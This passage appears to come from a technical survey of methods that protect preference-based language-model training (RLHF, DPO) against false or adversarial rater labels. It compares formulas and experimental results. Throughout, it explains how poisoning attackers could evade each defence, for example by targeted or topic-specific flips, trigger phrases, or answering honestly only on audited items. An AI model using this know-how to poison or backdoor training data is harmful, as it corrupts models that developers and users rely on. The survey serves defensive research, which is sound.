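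The researchers also trained simulated robots on comparisons from four raters, one of them inverted. On a sweeping task, TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. The success rate of PEBBLE, a standard method that weights all raters equally, stayed near zero. An inverted rater could be more useful than a random one. A walking robot scored 533 after 500 comparisons when an inverted rater was added to two reliable and two random raters, but 263 when the added rater was random.

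TriTrust works best against attackers who always lie. When the fourth rater inverted only a quarter or half of its labels, the method gave that rater a trust value near zero or slightly above. An attacker who lies about one topic but answers honestly on everything else would probably get normal trust and so keep full influence on that topic. Hosseini and colleagues leave context-dependent trust to future work.

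They also warn that TriTrust could invert the labels of a sincere minority. If most raters prefer cautious answers, a rater who prefers blunt ones would lose a majority vote, but under TriTrust that rater's labels could count in favour of caution.

### Estimating reliability and consensus

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization*, estimate reliability while training a language model. They assume that a single collective preference exists and that rater $k$ reports it correctly with probability $\eta_k$. If the model gives the rater's label a probability of $p$, the method's confidence in that label is

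$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}.$$

Training moves the model's probability for the label towards $w$, and the rater's reliability towards the average of $w$ over their labels. Suppose a rater with a reliability of 0.9 gives a label that the model considers only 5% likely. The confidence $w$ is 0.32, so the label pushes with a weight of $0.32 - 0.05 = 0.27$, compared with 0.95 under ordinary DPO. If the model considers the label only 0.1% likely, the weight falls below 0.01. The formula reverses a noisy label's push only if the rater's reliability is below one half, and otherwise weakens it, although Cao and colleagues describe the method as reversing the push.

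AlpacaEval 2 automatically measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers. On this test, the method raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 40.8% to 44.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. But the training data didn't identify the raters, so the researchers treated all the labels as coming from one person. The gains therefore show the benefit of discounting surprising labels, but they don't show whether rater histories help.

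A separate test with a much smaller model used two simulated raters, one with added random errors. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones, which the researchers measured against GPT-4o's labels. Their proof that the estimates converge covers only random errors that occur at the same rate across all of a rater's comparisons. It also assumes that the language model already matches the collective preference, which is what training is supposed to achieve.

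A developer could also divide the raters into 21 groups, train a reward model on each group's labels and score every response by the median of the 21 models. Ten attackers among 1,000 raters could corrupt at most ten of the models, so they couldn't push the median outside the range of the uncorrupted models' scores. But 100 attackers spread evenly would make up about a tenth of every group, so all 21 models would share the same bias, and so would the median. Grouping is more useful when attackers are likely to be concentrated, for instance among one vendor's workers. However, it leaves each model with only a twenty-first of the data.

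A related method, RGPO, estimates a consensus from inconsistent labels. According to Hosseini and colleagues, it then adjusts the size of each training update based on how much the raters agree, taking their reliability into account. Like a majority vote, the estimated consensus can still be wrong if raters make the same mistake.

### Correcting for random flips

If false labels are random and the developer knows how common they are, it can correct for them without finding them. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) does this by changing the loss. If $\ell(z)$ is the ordinary loss for the reported label, $\ell(-z)$ is the loss for the opposite label, and $\epsilon$ is the flip rate, the new loss is

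$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(z) - \epsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

At a flip rate of 30%, each reported label counts 1.75 times and the opposite label counts −0.75 times. If 30 of 100 copies of a comparison have flipped labels, the correct label counts $70 \times 1.75 - 30 \times 0.75 = 100$ times and the false one counts $30 \times 1.75 - 70 \times 0.75 = 0$ times. On average, this weighting cancels the effect of the flips on training.

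The correction can backfire when the flips aren't random. It adds $\epsilon/(1-2\epsilon)$ to the weight of every label, which is 0.75 at a flip rate of 30%. An ordinary weight shrinks towards zero as the model fits the label, but the corrected weight never falls below this added amount. When flips are random, similar comparisons with opposite labels offset the added weight. If an attacker flips every comparison of one kind, no opposite labels offset it, and the model keeps moving in the wrong direction.

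Yang and colleagues tested this in their work on Trim-K, using 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences. They flipped 30% of the labels and measured the KL divergence between each resulting model and one trained with DPO on clean data. This divergence is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ. When the flips were random, robust DPO reduced the divergence from 0.041 to 0.010, the best result of the methods tested. When the flips were chosen to steer the model towards a particular target, robust DPO raised the divergence from 0.289 to 1.079.

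Even without an attacker, some comparisons can also be more likely to be flipped than others, for example because raters may make more mistakes on long answers. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability for each comparison. Their method, FA-DPO, can base this estimate on the lengths of the responses, how predictable the text is to the model and how far apart the model scores the two responses. If the estimated probability is above one half, the method trains against the reported label.

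They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogue data, and on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI judge. In both datasets, they flipped some labels based on such features. The table shows how often the trained model ranked clean test comparisons correctly.

| Dataset and flipped labels | DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
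| UltraFeedback, 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| HH_Golden, 20% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| HH_Golden, 40% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% |

FA-DPO did so well because the flips followed the kind of pattern it looks for. In these tests, it estimated the flips from response lengths alone, which was enough to separate most of the false labels from the true ones. An attacker could choose flips by topic and keep them unrelated to length. The method's guarantee assumes random flips with accurately estimated probabilities, so it wouldn't cover that attack.

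### Treating false labels as rare outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that most labels are honest and a few may be wrong in any way. Their method, R3M, adds a correction $\delta_i$ to each comparison, so that the probability of the reported label becomes

$$\sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l) + \delta_i\big).$$

A positive correction explains a surprising label as an error by the rater, so the reward model doesn't have to change as much to fit it. The method charges a penalty of $\lambda\,|\delta_i|$ to keep such excuses rare. For a given reward model, the best correction is

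$$\delta_i = \max\big\{\log(1/\lambda - 1) - [r(y_w) - r(y_l)],\; 0\big\}.$$

With this correction, R3M caps each comparison's weight in the gradient at $\lambda$. If $\lambda = 0.5$ and the model scores the chosen response 3 below the rejected one, the correction is 3 and the weight falls from 0.95 to 0.5. A false label therefore keeps half of its maximum influence however implausible it is, whereas Cao and colleagues' method would reduce that influence almost to zero.

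Bukharin and colleagues prove that $s$ false labels among $n$ add at most a constant times $s/n$ to the squared error. This bound shrinks to zero only if false labels grow more slowly than the dataset. An attacker who always supplies 1% of the labels can cause an error that more data doesn't remove. The theorem also sets the penalty so high that the best correction is always zero. R3M is then the same as ordinary training, so the proof doesn't show that the corrections help.

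The evidence that they help is experimental. The researchers trained Llama-2 7B and had Claude 3 compare its answers with those of the starting model. R3M raised DPO's win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. It gave a positive correction to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons, and Claude disagreed with the human label more often on those than on the rest. Discarding doubtful comparisons and training again did about as well on summaries, at 62.6%, but took twice as much computation. R3M also beat DPO when the researchers flipped labels at random.

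In some of the tests on simulated robots, the researchers came closer to an attack by flipping the labels of the clearest comparisons, where the two options differed most. When they flipped about one in eight labels, a running robot earned 84% of the reward it could earn with the true reward function without R3M, and 87% with it. When they flipped a quarter, it earned 9% without R3M and 21% with it.

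R3M treats a label as suspicious when it conflicts with what the reward model has learned from the other labels. False labels that support one another may not look suspicious, especially if their comparisons contain a trigger phrase that no honest comparison includes. The labels of a sincere minority may also look like errors.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) makes a weaker assumption, allowing an attacker to corrupt both the options being compared and the labels in a fixed fraction of the pairs. The method finds a range of reward functions that could explain the data and chooses the model with the best worst-case performance across them. The bound on the remaining damage grows with the corrupted fraction and depends on how well the data covers the behaviour the developer wants. If the honest data contains nothing like the attacker's prompts,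 the method gives little protection on them. The result is theoretical and doesn't establish how well the method would work for a large language model.

### Keeping the rewards that fit most comparisons

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with all the reward functions a model could represent and discards those that fit too few of the labels. Each comparison in a batch gives one vote to every candidate that agrees with its label. The developer assumes that at most a share $\gamma$ of the labels in each batch is false, so a candidate survives a batch of $N$ comparisons if it gets at least $\lfloor (1-\gamma)N \rfloor$ votes.

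With ten comparisons and $\gamma = 0.2$, for example, a candidate needs eight votes to survive. If two labels are false, the true reward function still agrees with the other eight and survives. With $\gamma = 0$, a single false label would eliminate it permanently.

The guarantee covers deliberately chosen false labels as well as random ones, but only if every batch, and not just the average batch, stays within the assumed limit on false labels. If the limit is two in a batch of ten and each label has a 20% chance of being false, a batch exceeds the limit 32% of the time, and the chance that ten batches in a row all stay within it is only 2%. An attacker who can place three false labels in one batch can break the guarantee with that batch alone. Honest mistakes also count towards the limit, because the method assumes that a truthful rater always follows their true reward function.

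A higher $\gamma$ is safer, but it also keeps more wrong candidates and probably requires more comparisons. The method's bound on the number of comparisons needed applies only when every label is true. With neural networks, the program can store only a small sample of the surviving candidates, 16 in most of the tests, and the true reward function may not be among them.

The experiments used simulated raters and control tasks such as walking and balancing. The researchers flipped a set share of the labels in each batch and told the method the correct share. With 30% flipped, a walking robot scored 417 with the method and 277 with a reward model trained as in PEBBLE. With no flips, the scores were 459 and 444. In another walking test with 20% flipped, setting the assumed share to 30% did little harm, but setting it to zero greatly reduced performance. The researchers didn't test language models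 or attackers who chose which labels to flip.

### Removing the comparisons that could do most damage

Trim-K doesn't try to work out which labels are false. Yang and colleagues give each comparison a score for the damage a flip could do, and then drop the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores before training. In log-linear DPO, a flip shifts the gradient by a constant vector, so the score is the length of that vector:

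$$s_i = \beta\,\|v_i\|.$$

Flipping a label doesn't change this length, so an attacker who controls only labels can't change the scores. The developer also doesn't need to know who supplied the labels.

Dropping honest comparisons also changes the model, so Yang and colleagues divide the error into two parts. The defence bias is the change that trimming would cause if every label were honest. The surviving attack is the effect of flips among the comparisons that remain. If the attacker flips at most $K$ of $N$ labels, the difference between the gradient after trimming and the clean DPO gradient is at most

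$$\underbrace{\frac{K s_{(K+1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{defence bias}} + \underbrace{\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving attack}},$$

where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$th highest score.

For instance, suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons have a score of 2 and the rest have 0.5. Without a defence, 100 flips can shift the gradient by up to 0.2. After the developer removes the top 100, the surviving attack can shift it by at most 0.056. But the defence bias could be as large as 0.25, so the total bound is 0.306.

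This holds beyond the example. The bound on the defence bias includes the sum of the $K$ highest scores divided by $N$, which is already the most damage that $K$ flips can do to undefended DPO. Trim-K's guarantee is therefore never better than that of undefended DPO. The real bias may be much smaller, because the gradients of the removed comparisons partly cancel each other or resemble those of the remaining comparisons, but only experiments can show this.

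Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but gives less weight to the $K$ with the highest scores. The comparison ranked $j$ among these has weight $e^{-(K+1-j)/\tau}$. A smaller $\tau$ makes the method more like Trim-K. In the main test, with $K = 48{,}000$ and $\tau = 20{,}000$, the weights rose from about 0.09 for the highest score to almost 1 at the cutoff.

That test used the same 160,000 comparisons as the test of robust DPO, with 30% of the labels flipped. The versions with a penalty discourage the parameters from moving far from their starting values. Lower divergence is better.

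| Method | Random flips | Highest-scoring comparisons flipped | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K works well when the attacker flips exactly the comparisons it removes, leaving a divergence of 0.018. All of this is defence bias, since trimming the same comparisons from clean data gives the same result. The targeted attacker chose flips by the direction of the shifts they caused rather than by their size, and Trim-K removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons. Trimming alone then gave a worse result than no defence. The penalty accounted for most of the improvement against this attack, and adding trimming improved the result by a further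 9%. A method designed for a different problem, changes in the population of raters, did better still, with a divergence of 0.103.

Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. They measured divergence on pairs of responses here, so these figures aren't comparable with those above.

| Dataset and flipped labels | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
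|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences, 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences, 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF, 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF, 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback, 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback, 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

Soft-Trim-K with the penalty was within 0.002 of the last column throughout. At 30% corruption, trimming with the penalty beat undefended DPO on all three datasets, but it was only slightly better than the penalty alone. At 5%, the penalty did more harm than the attack. Most published attacks on preference data corrupt 5% or less, so a developer expecting one of those might do better without this defence.

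The developer also has to choose $K$ without knowing how many labels are false. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, the researchers chose the $K$ that brought the model closest to a clean one on held-out comparisons. The chosen $K$ was below 20% in 21 of 36 cases, and plain Trim-K usually did best when it removed nothing. A real developer wouldn't have a clean model to compare with.

All these models were weighted sums of fixed text features. In a preliminary test with a tiny neural network, trimming with the penalty reduced the divergence caused by a targeted attack to 0.115, compared with 0.141 for the penalty alone and 0.213 for undefended DPO. Recalculating the scores during training reduced it further, to 0.106. The constant-shift result doesn't apply to neural networks, so the guarantees don't either. Nobody appears to have tested the method by training a full language model.

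### Checking a small set of labels

When attackers make up half of the voters, a developer can't identify the honest side from votes alone, but a few labels that the developer trusts can break the tie. These labels would also show whether TriTrust's reward model is inverted. For example, if a reward model is right on 90% of comparisons when its direction is correct and 10% when it is inverted, testing it on ten trusted comparisons would reveal its direction more than 99% of the time.

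Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that trusted ratings can help even when most raters are adversarial. In their setting, raters judge the quality of items, and a manager wants to select the good ones. The reliable raters roughly agree with the manager, while the others may collude and answer in any way. The method has four main steps:

1. Each rater judges a random sample of the items.
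2. An algorithm estimates which items each rater would recommend, using the fact that reliable raters share similar tastes.
3. The manager rates a small random sample of the items.
4. The algorithm picks some raters at random and keeps the list of recommendations that best matches the manager's ratings.

If only 20% of raters are reliable, a random selection of 20 raters includes at least one reliable rater 99% of the time. The attackers may produce several consistent but false lists, but a false list will score badly on the manager's sample. An attacker's list can be chosen only if it scores well, in which case it is probably a good list. This fails if the attackers know which items the manager will check, since they could answer those honestly and lie about the rest.

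The manager's work is modest, but the raters' work may not be. Let $h$ be the share of reliable raters, $b$ the share of good items, and $\epsilon$ the share of bad items that the manager will accept in the final selection. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers of ratings needed are

$$\text{manager: } \frac{1}{b\,\epsilon^2}, \qquad \text{each rater: } \frac{1}{b\,h^3\,\epsilon^4}.$$

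Neither number grows with the size of the dataset. But with $b = 0.5$, $h = 0.2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formulas give 200 ratings for the manager and 2.5 million for each rater. Accepting 30% bad items reduces these to about 22 and 31,000, but the median rater in Community Alignment made only 67 comparisons. The theorem therefore shows that an honest minority can be enough in principle, but a typical preference dataset has far too few ratings per rater for the guarantee to apply.

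A developer could use trusted labels more simply, by checking each rater against them or auditing a random sample of the training data. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a sample of 500 comparisons will contain about five poisoned ones. But the auditors may not recognise them, especially if the attacker's preferred responses are good answers.

Trusted labels also have to come from people whose judgment and motives the developer trusts, and such people can be expensive. The experts in *GDPval* spent roughly an hour on each comparison, and at that rate 200 comparisons would take one person five weeks of full-time work. On questions of taste, the choice of trusted people decides whose preferences count as correct. If they all prefer cautious answers, the method will treat people who like blunt ones as unreliable.

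### How the defences compare

In the second column, "random" marks guarantees that cover only random errors. Some rows give shares of raters and others give shares of labels, so the shares aren't directly comparable.

| Defence | What it tolerates | Needs rater identities? | Needs trusted data? | Evidence on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label vote | Omniscient adversaries up to a share of $1 - 1/(2p)$ of raters; blind inverters up to half | Only to stop repeat voting | No | Common in practice, but rarely tested against attackers |
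| Sign vote | The same limits, if honest gradients share one target | Yes | No | One liar among five in federated training; none with attackers on preference data |
| TriTrust | No proven share; in simulations, fewer inverted raters than reliable ones | Yes | No | None |
| Cao and colleagues' reliability estimates | Random, and only if the model is already accurate | Yes, to judge individual raters | No | Models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, all labels treated as one rater's |
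| Median of group reward models | Fewer corrupted groups than honest ones | Yes | No | No attack test described here |
| Robust DPO | Random, at a known rate below half | No | No | Models of up to 8 billion parameters, weak when many flips depend on the comparison |
| FA-DPO | Random, with accurately estimated flip probabilities | No | No | Models of up to 8 billion parameters, simulated flips |
| R3M | A number of false labels that grows more slowly than the dataset | No | No | Llama-2 7B, original labels and random flips |
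| Corruption-robust offline learning | A fixed fraction of pairs, with damage that grows with the fraction | No | No | None known |
| Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting | A chosen share of false labels in every batch | No | No | None |
| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K | Up to $K$ chosen flips, but with no better a bound than undefended DPO | No | No | Only simple models built on fixed text features |
| Trusted reference labels | Even a majority of adversarial raters, given enough ratings from each rater | Yes | Yes | None for the 2016 method |
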